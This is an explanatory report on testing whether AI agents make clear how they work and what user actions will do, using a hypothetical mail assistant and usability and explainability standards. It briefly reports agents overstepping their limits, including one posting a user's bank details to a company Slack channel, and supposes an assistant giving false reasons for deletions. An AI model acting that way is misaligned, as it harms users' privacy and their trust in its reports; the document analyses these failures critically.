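# Testing whether an AI system makes clear how it works and what a user's actions will do

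## What it means to understand an AI system

An AI system is understandable to the extent that its intended users can work out how it operates and what their own actions will do. Designers of ordinary software have long treated understandability as part of usability. Explainable AI, a younger field, builds and tests explanations, meaning anything a system presents to show how it works or why it produced an output. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) found that machine-learning researchers tend to score explanations numerically, while researchers in human-computer interaction test them with people.

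The question has become more pressing with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on the user's behalf. A user who misunderstands a chatbot may get a poor answer, but with an agent they can lose money or files. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) mentions shopping agents that leak a credit card number and coding agents that overwrite family photos.

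One hypothetical example is a mail assistant, an agent with access to one person's mailbox. It sorts incoming messages, drafts replies and deletes what it classes as junk. Before its first deletion, it shows a permission prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse an action. One button is labelled "Always allow". Every message also has a control labelled "Show fewer like this". Similar products exist. Egbon (2026), in *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*, warns against letting Anthropic's model Claude send mail without the user's approval.

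Someone who uses an AI assistant to filter email needs to understand how the assistant works and what their own actions will do. Understanding how it works includes knowing what it reads, what makes it treat a message as junk, and whether it learns from corrections. Understanding an action means knowing its immediate and later effects. For example, clicking "Show fewer like this" removes one newsletter today, but it may also hide next month's invoice from the same company. People can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A user may know that the assistant learns from every click but not know which future messages a click will affect.

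### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman gave a widely used account of these difficulties. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how far AI assistants support their users' agency, traces the account to his 1986 work. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman describes two gulfs between a person and a device. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to operate the device, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling what it has done in response.

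Norman's example is a filing cabinet. His landlady wanted some papers from the top drawer, but it would not open. When pulling failed, she did not know what else to try, and she blamed herself, wrongly in Norman's view. Norman pictured a mechanism inside the cabinet that had slipped out of alignment. That picture gave him a plan. He wiggled the drawer, twisted the front panel, then banged it with his palm, and the drawer opened.

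Designers narrow the gulf of execution with visible cues, constraints that rule out wrong moves, and layouts that match controls to their effects. They narrow the gulf of evaluation with feedback. A good conceptual model, an idea of how the system works inside, helps narrow both, so knowing how a system works is hard to separate fully from knowing the results of an action.

Norman divides the cycle into seven stages. The user forms a goal, plans an action, specifies the steps and performs them, then perceives the result, interprets it and compares it with the goal. For "Show fewer like this", the first half of the cycle is easy because the button is labelled and takes one click. The second half is much harder because the user sees one message disappear, but anything else the click has changed shows up only as mail that doesn't appear, perhaps weeks later. "Always allow" has a related fault.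 The user gets feedback on a deletion only after it happens, which is too late to help if the assistant has also emptied the bin. Users need to know what controls like these will do before they press them.

Language models have added a third gulf, between what users intend and the prompts they write. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this "gulf of envisioning", a term from Subramonyam and colleagues. Users tend to underspecify their requests. For example, a user who types "clear out the old newsletters" has not said how old they must be, or whether a receipt from a newsletter's publisher counts.

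### The questions users ask

The gulfs locate the trouble, but they do not list what a user would have to find out. Brian Lim and Anind Dey, who study context-aware software (programs that adapt to their user's situation), approached that through the types of question people ask of intelligent systems. Five of them fit the mail assistant well:

- What did it do? (Which messages went today?)
- Why? (Why did the bank's letter go to junk?)
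- Why not? (Why did this obvious advert stay?)
- What if? (What happens if I press "Always allow"?)
- How to? (How do I get the newsletters back without the adverts?)

Early systems mostly answered questions about what had already happened. One experimental email sorter, for example, could explain why it had filed a message in one place and not another. But users deciding whether to press a button need answers to "what if" and "how to" questions.

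An AI agent can leave users unsure both why it made a choice and what their own actions will do. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, gave eight people an Excel add-in whose agent paused at each step, described the step in plain language and let the user correct it. One participant complained that the agent did not explain why it had chosen one option over others. Five of the eight hesitated to make corrections because they could not foresee how an edit would affect later steps; one wanted to know what "exactly is going to change". Participants also complained that they could not undo a step. All eight used language models frequently, so unfamiliarity with AI probably did not cause the hesitation. The group was too small to show how common the hesitation is.

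### Mental models and the feeling of understanding

A user who answers such questions without looking anything up relies on a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves, which may be right or wrong. This idea may be only loosely connected to the facts. Norman concedes that he had no evidence that his blow to the filing cabinet had jarred the mechanism into place. Likewise, the mailbox owner may believe that the assistant keeps all mail from people in the address book. That belief may seem to be confirmed for months because those people happen to send the kind of mail the assistant keeps.

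Smooth use is therefore weak evidence of a correct mental model, and users' own reports can also be unreliable. Perceived understanding is how well users say they understand a system. Demonstrated understanding is what they show by answering, predicting or acting correctly. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil had people produce explanatory diagrams of everyday objects and found that they systematically overestimated how well they understood those objects.

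People misjudge AI systems in a similar way. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which participants expected the system to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. An explanation that made those participants more trusting would have left them worse off. Davis and colleagues want researchers to judge an explanation by measuring what people can do with it rather than how much they trust the system. They recommend an experiment in which everyone performs the same task, but a randomly chosen group works without the explanation. The difference in performance between the groups is the measure of the explanation's value.

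That design shows whether an explanation helps, but it may reveal little about how the user thinks the AI works. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, see promise in having users predict what the AI will decide and then interviewing them. The predictions show how well a user's mental model works, and the interview can reveal what it contains. An owner who predicts every deletion correctly but for the wrong reason would pass the prediction test and reveal the mistake in the interview.

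### Understanding as a set of abilities

Researchers still need to settle what would count as demonstrating that someone understands an AI system. Speith and colleagues propose treating this understanding as a set of abilities related to the system, and they sort these abilities into six clusters. The examples in the right-hand column apply the clusters to the mail assistant.

| Ability | What the person can do | With the mail assistant |
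|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Tell what a piece of output signifies | Read a grey tag as "due for deletion" |
| Assessing | Judge when an output is inadequate or risky | Notice that a tax letter does not belong in junk |
| Predicting | Anticipate what the system will do with an input | Say which of ten new messages it will delete |
| Intervening | Act on the system to reach a chosen result | Bring the newsletters back without the adverts |
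| Explaining | Give the causes of an output, or describe how the parts interact | Tell a colleague why the tax letter went to junk |
| Designing | Specify the parts and how they produce the result | Draw up a mail sorter that meets set requirements |

The abilities are listed roughly from least to most demanding, with intervening and explaining on the same level. Speith and colleagues allow for exceptions to this order and do not want every explanation to aim for the most demanding ability. Which ability matters depends on who needs it and for what; the mailbox owner, for example, does not need the ability to design.

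Predicting and intervening matter most for the assistant's two controls, and they require reasoning in opposite directions. To predict, a person reasons from the conditions to their likely consequence, and can learn to do so just by watching. To intervene, the person reasons back from the result they want to the change that would produce it, which usually requires knowing which factors affect the result. After a month, the owner may predict quite reliably that the assistant will remove shop newsletters, but still not know whether the cause is the sender, the wording or the owner's own habit of leaving them unopened. In that case, the owner cannot tell which of these to change.

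An account of this kind is testable because researchers can set a task for each ability and score the result. Some philosophers say that understanding consists in handling mental representations, which an experimenter cannot observe. Speith and colleagues instead point to existing experiments. Piltaver and colleagues, for instance, tested people on decision trees, which are models that reach an output through a chain of simple tests. Participants had to derive a tree's output from an input and identify which values would have to change to alter that output.

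Someone might understand a system and still fail such tests because they lack the words to explain it or the means to act on it. Speith and colleagues grant that abilities may not capture the whole concept of understanding, but reply that the concept only needs to be specified well enough to be useful. That reply seems right for a person deciding whether to press a delete button, since understanding they can't use won't stop them from deleting mail they want to keep.

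It is harder to rule out people who pass without understanding. A participant can repeat an explanation or guess. Speith and colleagues would ask participants to put the explanation in their own words and to make predictions across a range of altered cases. Using several cases makes it harder to pass by guessing. If the assistant either keeps or deletes each message, someone who guesses by tossing a coin gets one case right half the time but ten in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. The choice of cases also matters, because if the assistant keeps nine messages in ten, a participant who always answers "keep" scores 90% without understanding the assistant.

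Krishnan would rather drop the concept and directly address the aims that understanding is supposed to serve, such as fairness. Speith and colleagues respond that many of those aims require the same few abilities, so describing the abilities separately saves work and makes clear what an explanation must contribute. The mail assistant example gives their response some support, because a count of wrongly deleted messages would reveal a bad outcome but not whether the owner could have predicted it.

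### What makes AI harder than ordinary software

An agent may respond differently each time it gets the same instruction, whereas the delete key in an ordinary mail program does the same thing every time. Bansal and colleagues trace part of this variation to the underlying models, whose outputs are partly random. Removing that randomness does not make an agent fully repeatable, because the agent's own actions change its surroundings and the next run can go differently. When testing whether users can predict what an agent will do, the tester therefore has to run the agent several times to find out whether there is a single right answer before marking a user's answer wrong.

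Behaviour also changes over time. The provider can replace the model behind the mail assistant overnight, changing how it sorts mail without changing any of the buttons. An owner whose mental model was accurate in September may therefore be wrong in December. Behaviour can also differ between users. If the assistant learns from what each owner opens and ignores, two people who press "Show fewer like this" on the same newsletter can get different results. No manual can describe both mailboxes in detail, and testing one reveals little about the other.

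Understanding an AI system also means knowing how far a single approval reaches. An agent may break a task into many steps, and Bansal and colleagues note that several agents with different roles and privileges sometimes share the work. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, retells a case from Business Insider. Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to report each month on his personal bank accounts. He gave it read-only access and told it to report only in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". It posted the first report, with his balance and biggest expenses, in a channel called "Exec-team" on his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. Mac had connected Slack to one of his agents, and all his agents shared the same connections. The case shows how someone can set sensible limits on one agent and still be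 caught out by a permission that reaches further than he knew, though a second-hand account of one man's experience cannot show how often this happens.

Agents also have more ordinary faults. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) examined how novices used commercial agents and identified usability barriers that limit how well people can delegate work to them and oversee it.

### Four questions about one button

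Suppose "Always allow" permits every later deletion, in every folder, until the owner withdraws the permission. To find out whether the owner understands the button, an evaluator has to answer four questions, and a yes to one does not guarantee a yes to the next.

An evaluator can check whether a system displays the relevant information by reading the screen. A permission prompt, for example, may show everything the permission allows, or only two words and a button. Usability specialists use the term "self-descriptiveness" for the criterion that a system shows, where needed, what it can do and how to use it.

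To check whether an explanation is true, the evaluator has to compare it with what the assistant does, because reading the screen more carefully won't reveal a false statement. For example, a prompt might state that the permission covers only the junk folder when the assistant also deletes from the archive.

*Does the user understand it?* Users may not read a true and complete sentence, or may be misled by it. To test understanding, the evaluator can ask the owner what the assistant will now do with a given message, which is called forward simulation. Owners sometimes pass even when the system gives no explanation, because they learned the answer from an earlier loss.

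A user may understand an AI system but not act on that understanding. For example, they may know exactly what a permission covers and still press "Always allow" because it is the fortieth prompt of the day. Researchers can test this only by observing what users do, in an experiment or in ordinary use.

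## How usability and explainability standards define the requirement

An evaluator needs a written rule for what counts as enough to judge whether the "Always allow" prompt shows the owner enough. Many such rules come from the software quality standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. These standards are voluntary, whereas the EU AI Act makes some transparency duties law. The standards are built around a quality model, which lists characteristics such as reliability and security and divides each into narrower subcharacteristics that an evaluator can measure.

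### From understandability to self-descriptiveness

Understandability was a subcharacteristic of usability in ISO/IEC 9126-1, the quality model of the early 2000s. In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2000) defined it as the capability of software to let users work out whether it suits them and how to use it for a given task. According to a note, understandability depends on the documentation and on the initial impressions the software gives. This works for a program whose behavior stays the same, but less well for an assistant that has spent months learning from its owner's clicks.

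The definition does not cover why the software produced a particular result. ISO/IEC 9126-1 had a criterion called analysability for how well someone can diagnose failures in the software, but listed it under maintainability, with the criteria for modifying and testing programs. Under that scheme, finding out why a letter went to the wrong folder was mostly a job for whoever repaired the program, though explainable AI later made it a question for users.

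A companion report, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2003), contained a table of "understandability metrics". ISO/IEC withdrew the report in June 2016 and replaced it with ISO/IEC 25023, which is now being revised.

ISO/IEC (2011) replaced the 9126-1 quality model with ISO/IEC 25010, which used "appropriateness recognizability" in place of understandability. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines appropriateness recognizability as a product's capacity to let users see that it suits their needs. The notes mention demonstrations, tutorials and a website's home page, which help people decide whether to adopt a product. Understandability also covered whether users could understand how to use the product, which the new definition leaves out.

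Self-descriptiveness, which ISO/IEC added in 2023, brought that concern back. Under ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), the draft revision of ISO/IEC 25023, a product's capabilities and use should be immediately obvious, without a long search through the product or other resources. Listing the folders that "Always allow" covers inside the prompt could meet this standard, but listing them on a help page would not. The description doesn't mention the consequences of a user's action. A strict evaluator can still count deleting archived mail among the product's "capabilities", while a lenient one can pass the product once the owner knows how to grant the permission.

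In the same 2023 edition, ISO/IEC replaced the heading "usability" with "interaction capability", which covers the attributes of a product that let people interact with it. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 25019, now covers usability, which concerns whether users achieve their tasks with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specific setting. ISO/IEC describes interaction capability as a prerequisite for usability. A high score for self-descriptiveness therefore means that the product has something its users need, but doesn't show whether they achieved their tasks.

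### The ergonomic principles

For more detail on self-descriptiveness, ISO/IEC refers evaluators to ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*. Part 110, which ISO revised in 2020, has seven principles: suitability for the user's tasks, self-descriptiveness, conformity with user expectations, learnability, controllability, use error robustness and user engagement.

Several of these apply to the mail assistant. The recommendations on self-descriptiveness concern whether information is present and obvious, and whether the system clearly indicates its processing status. If the assistant is still working through the archive an hour after the owner pressed "Always allow", the screen should show that. Use error robustness covers avoiding, tolerating and recovering from mistakes. Learnability includes recommendations about exploration, which is a low-risk way to learn a drawing program, but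 pressing "Always allow" just to find out what it does is risky.

ISO wrote the principles for all interactive systems, but the scope statement excludes the specifics of some fields, such as AI features. An evaluator can apply the principles to the assistant's buttons but should not expect them to settle questions peculiar to AI. For example, they may not settle whether an assistant is being inconsistent or working properly when it learns from the owner to treat a sender's mail differently.

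Some older guidance dealt more directly with the effects of actions. In *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* (1986), Smith and Mosier wanted every user action to produce a noticeable reaction, and the computer to take no extra, possibly unrecognised actions beyond those the user had specified. They warned against "smart shortcuts", in which the computer performs a step the user would surely have taken, because these risk confusing all but the most expert users.

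An agent breaks that rule by design, since people use agents to avoid specifying every step. Smith and Mosier also recommend that the display always indicate the context when a control's consequences depend on it, which fits agents better. The effect of "Always allow" depends on which folders and accounts the assistant can reach, so the permission prompt should name them.

### Four ratios for the mail assistant

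The draft of ISO/IEC 25023, dated 17 January 2026, defines numerical measures for such criteria. Most are ratios, X = A/B, where B is the number of items that should have some property and A is the number that do. For the measures below, X ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The committee may still change the measures before publication.

The table applies four measures to the mail assistant, using invented counts. In this example, the assistant can display 40 different messages and supports 10 user tasks, such as reviewing the day's deletions or restoring an email.

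| Measure and code | A | B | Invented count | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message clarity (IOp-2-G) | Messages that convey the right outcome or instructions | All messages | 36 of 40 | 0.90 |
| Undo capability (IOp-6-S) | Tasks that offer undo or ask the user to re-confirm | Tasks where users could benefit from either | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Self-explanatory user interface (ILe-3-G) | For each task, interfaces that need no study, training or outside help | For each task, all interfaces used | All of them in 7 tasks, half in 3 | 0.85 |
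| Self-descriptiveness (ISd-1-G) | Tasks with understandable information for performing them | All user tasks | 9 of 10 | 0.90 |

The self-explanatory interface measure needs an extra step because it starts with a separate ratio for each task. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the counts for task i and n is the number of tasks, the natural way to combine them is to take the mean:

X = (A₁/B₁ + A₂/B₂ + … + Aₙ/Bₙ) / n

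For the mail assistant, seven tasks score 1 and three score 0.5, so X = (7 + 1.5)/10 = 0.85.

ISO/IEC sets no pass mark for these measures, because acceptable values depend on the kind of product, what is at stake and what its users need. A score of 0.90 for message clarity might satisfy the buyer of a photo album, but in the mail assistant, one of the four unclear messages could be the "Always allow" prompt. That prompt counts the same as a notice that sorting has finished, so rewriting it would raise the score only to 0.925.

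Undo capability comes closest to covering the consequences of an action, but a task counts if it either lets the user reverse the action or asks for confirmation again. An "Are you sure?" box therefore counts as much as a button that brings the mail back, even if the user doesn't know what they are confirming. The measure is also optional. Its code ends in S, which marks specific measures that evaluators may choose to add, while codes ending in G mark generic measures that ISO/IEC recommends as a baseline.

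The baseline has some protection against harmful actions. One generic measure, avoidance of use error, includes asking for confirmation before an action that has significant consequences and that the user cannot undo. ISO/IEC gives the example of an application that makes the user confirm each file deletion. "Always allow" is meant to remove that step. When the owner presses it, one confirmation replaces hundreds, so its wording about later deletions matters far more.

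An evaluator can add a measure for this, since ISO/IEC allows additional ones. B could be the number of controls with lasting effects, and A the number of those whose label or prompt states the effects before the user acts. If the assistant has five such controls and only two meet the condition, X is 0.40, compared with its score of 0.90 for self-descriptiveness.

### Why a high ratio can hide poor understanding

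All four ratios describe the product, and an evaluator can sometimes calculate them without involving any users. ISO/IEC expects evaluators to measure operability, the group that includes message clarity and undo capability, by testing with operators or end users. But the draft also lets them review requirements, design specifications or user manuals instead, so the same score of 0.90 can come from a test with twenty people or from one person reading a manual.

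In *Analysis and Measurement of Internal Usability Metrics through Code Annotations*, Schramme and Macías (2019) applied the second approach in full, building a tool for Java programs based on the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 25023. For each function in the code, an expert enters true or false for properties such as whether the documentation describes it completely. The tool then calculates the usability ratios when the program compiles, before anyone has run it. Even the ratio for whether functions are evident to users is calculated from the expert's true or false entries.

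Schramme and Macías designed the tool for a sensible purpose, which was to warn programmers of problems early enough to fix them before user testing. They treat its scores as predictors of usability, but they recruited their 32 participants to compare the tool with calculating the measures by hand. If an expert can fill in the value of "evident to users" from the source code, the resulting ratio reflects the expert's opinion of the product, and it still has to be checked whether users would agree.

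Bringing in users helps, but the ratio is still a share of messages rather than people, so the evaluator must decide how many people have to understand a message before it counts as clear. Suppose that 20 people read all 40 of the assistant's messages, and that 12 of the 20 understand each one. If a majority is enough, all 40 messages pass and X is 1.00. If the evaluator requires 16 of the 20, none pass and X is 0. The entry for message clarity does not set this threshold, so two honest evaluators could report opposite results from the same data.

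The self-explanatory interface measure is closer to a test of understanding, because it concerns first-time users completing specific tasks without help. But users can complete a task without understanding what they did. For example, a newcomer can approve a deletion by pressing "Always allow" while believing that the permission covers only one message. For self-descriptiveness, ISO/IEC notes that users' background knowledge affects how well they understand information, and suggests that evaluators take this into account. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow without finding out what particular users know.

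Schramme and Macías also report a broader complaint from Bevan and colleagues, that the 2016 edition describes its measures in too little detail to be of much use to usability engineers. The 2026 draft gives more detail in places, but evaluators still have to judge for themselves what counts as "understandable information". The ratios are still useful for finding gaps. A score of 9 out of 10 for self-descriptiveness means that the assistant offers no understandable information for one task, and evaluators can see that this is a fault without testing it with users.

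### Transparency and control in the draft AI standard

ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the general quality model to AI. According to the draft second edition, ISO/IEC's *Software engineering* (2025), AI needs additional criteria because AI systems can replace human decisions, work from incomplete data, behave probabilistically and adapt during operation. Voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026, but its catalogue page still listed it as under development in June 2026. A European listing gives July 2027 as the publication date. The 2023 edition stays in force until the second is published.

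The draft places two AI criteria, transparency and user controllability, next to self-descriptiveness under interaction capability. ISO/IEC defines transparency as the degree to which "appropriate information about the AI system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". This can include the system's features and components as well as design goals, choices and assumptions. The definition covers more people than self-descriptiveness does, because auditors and regulators are also stakeholders, but it requires less for the person using the system. The mail assistant's provider could communicate a good deal of appropriate information in a long document about the model and its training, without putting any of it near the "Always allow" button.

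User controllability is the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in the system's functioning in a timely manner. ISO/IEC considers this important where unexpected behaviour cannot be completely avoided. The mail assistant would have good user controllability if the owner could immediately halt a round of deletions. ISO/IEC lists intervenability, which covers an operator stepping in to prevent harm, as a separate criterion under security.

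The draft mentions explainability in a note on societal and ethical risk, alongside fairness, privacy and accountability, but gives it no separate entry in the product quality model. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), published in September as technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, covers explainability at length. It describes approaches and methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including industry and policy makers. It is mainly useful for choosing how to produce an explanation, and an evaluator still needs criteria for judging the explanation's quality.

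### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has criteria of that kind. For NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the following principles:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
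- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the process behind it.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

Suppose the mail assistant deletes a water bill and displays "You never open mail from this sender." This is an explanation that almost anyone can understand, but it is inaccurate if the assistant would have kept the bill without the word "offer" in the subject line. The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. The assistant can be wrong to delete the bill and still give the true reason, which helps the owner correct it. A false explanation of an accurate decision does more lasting damage to the owner's mental model, because nothing goes wrong to expose the error.

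The knowledge limits principle covers cases that the system should not handle. If the designers built the assistant for English and a letter arrives in Welsh, the assistant should leave the letter where it is and tell the owner why. There was little need for older usability criteria to cover this, because a conventional mail filter applies its rules in any language and produces no confidence estimate. When a system produces a fluent answer to almost any input, its limits are among the most useful things for a user to know.

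### Levels of transparency for users

The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, took a different approach and set levels of transparency that an assessor can check. It published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) described an earlier draft, which defined transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and presented in a form meaningful to the person receiving it. The draft set separate levels for five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

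The levels for users, in the abbreviated version that Winfield and colleagues gave for robots, translate easily to the mail assistant:

| Level | What the draft required | A version for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No explanation of any kind |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A help page on what the assistant sorts and deletes |
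| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A practice mailbox with invented mail |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A reason for each deletion, on request |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | An answer to "What would you do if I pressed 'Always allow'?" |

The draft left level 5 undefined for users. Levels 1 to 4 are not cumulative, so a designer may offer the simulation and skip the manual. Level 4 matters most for the assistant's two controls. Winfield and colleagues give examples from a care robot, whose user might ask what it would do if they fell or forgot to take their medicine. They expect the answers to help the user build a mental model of how the robot will behave. The question about forgetting medicine concerns the user's own conduct, as does a question about pressing a button.

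In 2021 Winfield and colleagues judged levels 3 and 4 to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. A mail assistant built on a language model can now produce a fluent reply to any question of that form, so the function itself is easy to provide. Making the reply match what the assistant would do is harder. The draft's definition requires honesty, and Winfield and colleagues explain that false or deceptive information cannot comply. Yet the test for each level is whether the required property is demonstrably present. An assessor who awards level 4 after one plausible answer has not checked that the answer is honest, as the definition requires.

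The worked examples show that such an assessment can award levels without involving users. Winfield and colleagues assess an imaginary robot teddy bear and award it levels 1 and 2 for users. The only evidence is a manual for parents, which explains risks such as a child becoming addicted to the toy, and an interactive online guide for parents and children. The assessment does not include any parent's answers about either.

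Their other example, an imaginary hospital cleaning robot, does not need levels 3 and 4 because it has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. That seems a reasonable way to set the requirement. By the same reasoning, the mail assistant needs level 4, because lights and sounds could not convey what it might do with every message.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for at least one of the five groups. In principle, a mail assistant could comply by providing a recording device for accident investigators while explaining nothing to its owner. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare claim of compliance would mislead, and they want assessors to report the level for every group. They also cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which explanations made people overconfident in a model. A higher level can therefore leave users with a less accurate sense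 of how much to trust a system than a lower level would.

### What the AI criteria add and what they leave out

The table pairs each usability criterion with its nearest counterpart among the AI criteria. The pairings are approximate because the committees wrote the criteria for different purposes.

| Usability criterion | Nearest AI criterion | What carries over | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
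| Self-descriptiveness | Transparency | People get information about the system | Design choices and assumptions come in; the information no longer has to be obvious at the point of use |
| Message clarity | Meaningful explanation | The wording suits its readers | The message has to make reasons clear, as well as outcomes and instructions |
| Error messages with a cause and a remedy | Explanation; "why did you just do that?" | The system gives reasons | Ordinary outputs need reasons too; the remedy drops out |
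| Messages that convey the right outcome | Explanation accuracy; honesty | Statements have to be true | Truth extends to the process behind the result |
| Appropriateness recognizability | Knowledge limits | The product has to fit the need | The question arises for every input, and the system has to answer it |
| Conformity with user expectations | "What would you do if …?" | Users can anticipate behaviour | Users can ask, and depend less on consistency |
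| Controllability and undo | User controllability | The user can step in | Timing becomes explicit; reversal and confirmation drop out |

The demand for reasons is older than explainability. The 2026 draft of ISO/IEC 25023, for example, has a generic measure for the proportion of error messages that state why the error occurred and how to resolve it. With AI systems, a wider range of events needs a reason. In conventional software an error is an exception, and the program can usually report that it has happened. When the mail assistant bins a tax letter, it registers no error because it has processed the letter normally, but the owner still needs to know why the letter was binned.

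The AI criteria extend the demand for reasons but tend to drop the demand to say how to resolve the problem. NIST's four principles concern the system's outputs, processes and limits. An assistant could satisfy all four, and give a true and readable reason for every deletion, without telling the owner what "Show fewer like this" will do to next month's invoices. User controllability does concern the user's actions, but mainly whether the user can intervene in time. Only the word "appropriately" suggests that they should know what the intervention will do. When Sabouri and colleagues tested a spreadsheet agent, the hesitant users could intervene at every step but could not foresee the results.

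Some standards and guidelines do cover the effects of a user's actions. Level 4 of the IEEE draft covers them if the user thinks to ask. Microsoft's guidelines for human-AI interaction, which experts use in inspections, include one on conveying the consequences of user actions. The draft of ISO/IEC 25059 also keeps the older subcharacteristics, including self-descriptiveness, operability and user error protection, so an evaluator who applies the whole model still has to consider undo and confirmation. The effects of actions can go untested when a team tests an AI product against explainability criteria alone.

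A workable requirement for "Always allow" has to draw on both usability and explainability standards. Under usability standards, the prompt itself would have to state which folders and accounts the permission covers, how long it lasts and whether deleted mail can be recovered, all before the owner presses anything. Explainability standards would add that every part of that statement must be true of what the assistant does, including after the provider changes the model.

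## Inspection by experts

In a usability inspection, trained evaluators apply criteria such as self-descriptiveness to a system's screens without watching anyone use it. They can work from a prototype or even a paper sketch, so a team can inspect the "Always allow" prompt before it puts anyone's mail at risk.

### Heuristic evaluation

In a heuristic evaluation, several people compare an interface with a short list of general design principles, called heuristics. The best-known list has ten, including keeping users informed about what the system is doing, letting them undo actions and preventing errors. Jakob Nielsen, in *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*, describes the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

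1. The organiser recruits three to five evaluators and gives them the heuristics. Evaluators who don't know the field also get a scenario listing the steps of some typical tasks.
2. Each evaluator inspects the interface alone, usually for an hour or two, so that nobody influences anyone else's findings.
3. The evaluator goes through the interface at least twice, once to get a feel for the flow and then again to examine particular elements.
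4. The evaluator records each problem separately and explains which principle the design violates. A plain dislike does not count.
5. When everyone has finished, the evaluators pool their lists.

An evaluator can write several entries about one button. For "Always allow", an evaluator might record that the prompt doesn't name any folders, that users can't recover mail after the assistant empties the bin, and that the assistant never asks again before deleting from the archive. Nielsen wants separate entries because a redesign may fix one fault and leave the others.

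Evaluators may ask the product team questions, which participants in a user test usually can't. Nielsen advises against helping evaluators until they are clearly in trouble and have commented on the problem. For example, an evaluator who has to ask what the "Always allow" button covers has found a fault, and should write it down before hearing the answer.

### A walkthrough of "Always allow"

The cognitive walkthrough is narrower. Evaluators follow one task step by step and consider what an imagined newcomer would do. According to the handbook chapter *Cognitive Walkthrough* (2014), the method is based on a theory that people often learn products by exploring them, and its inventors designed it for things like cash machines and museum kiosks.

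The team first describes the user, chooses a task and lists each action in the task with the system's response. For each action, the team then tries to tell a believable story in which the user succeeds. If it can't, it records a failure and what the user would have needed to know.

Suppose the user has had email for years but has never used an agent. The user's task is to stop the assistant from asking before it deletes junk. The assistant shows a prompt about 12 junk messages. The user presses "Always allow", the prompt closes and the messages disappear. As before, the permission covers every folder. The questions below come from Wharton and colleagues, as worded in DePaul University's *Cognitive Walkthrough*.

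| Question | Answer for "Always allow" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the user try to achieve the right effect? | The owner wants to free the assistant to delete junk. The button frees it to delete anything. | Failure |
| Will the user notice that the correct action is available? | The button is in the middle of the prompt. | Success |
| Will the user associate the correct action with the effect they want? | "Always" suggests that the questions will stop. | Success |
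| After the correct action, will the user see progress? | The prompt closes and the junk goes. | Success |

The button passes three of the four questions because it does what the owner wanted. Its other effects are the problem, and only the question about the right effect exposes them. The 2014 chapter has "right action" in place of "right effect", and the button passes that version too because the owner will try to press it. Lewis and Rieman's revision, also on DePaul's list, is safer because evaluators consider whether users will be trying to produce "whatever effect the action has".

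Rick Spencer's streamlined version has only two questions, whether users will know what to do and whether they will know they did it right. An "Always allow" option could pass both. A team short of time would do better to keep the longer list and walk through fewer tasks.

Choosing those tasks is also difficult. According to the chapter, the method is slow and usually covers only a few tasks, and its theory gives no guidance on which to pick. If the system asks for a permission, one of the tasks should be withdrawing it. The method is harder to use on agents, because the team has to write down the system's response to each action in advance, and an agent may respond differently each time.

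### Guidelines written for AI

General heuristics don't cover everything specific to AI. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues at Microsoft condensed 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research into 18 guidelines. Four of the guidelines directly concern understandability.

| Guideline | What an inspector would look for in the mail assistant |
|---|---|
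| 1. Make clear what the system can do | A list of what it can read, send and delete |
| 2. Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | An indication of how often it bins wanted mail |
| 11. Make clear why the system did what it did | A reason beside each deleted message |
| 16. Convey the consequences of user actions | A description of what each control will change |

Guideline 16 is the closest match to the assistant's two controls. In the 2019 study, one evaluator cited as a good example a social network that told users hiding an advert would affect which adverts they saw later. Microsoft's *Convey the consequences of user actions* gives designers two main patterns. Feedforward tells users what an action will do before they take it, and feedback tells them afterwards what it did. Under "Show fewer like this", feedforward might be a line warning that the assistant will also hide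 the sender's invoices. Feedback might be a notice that the assistant has hidden three invoices.

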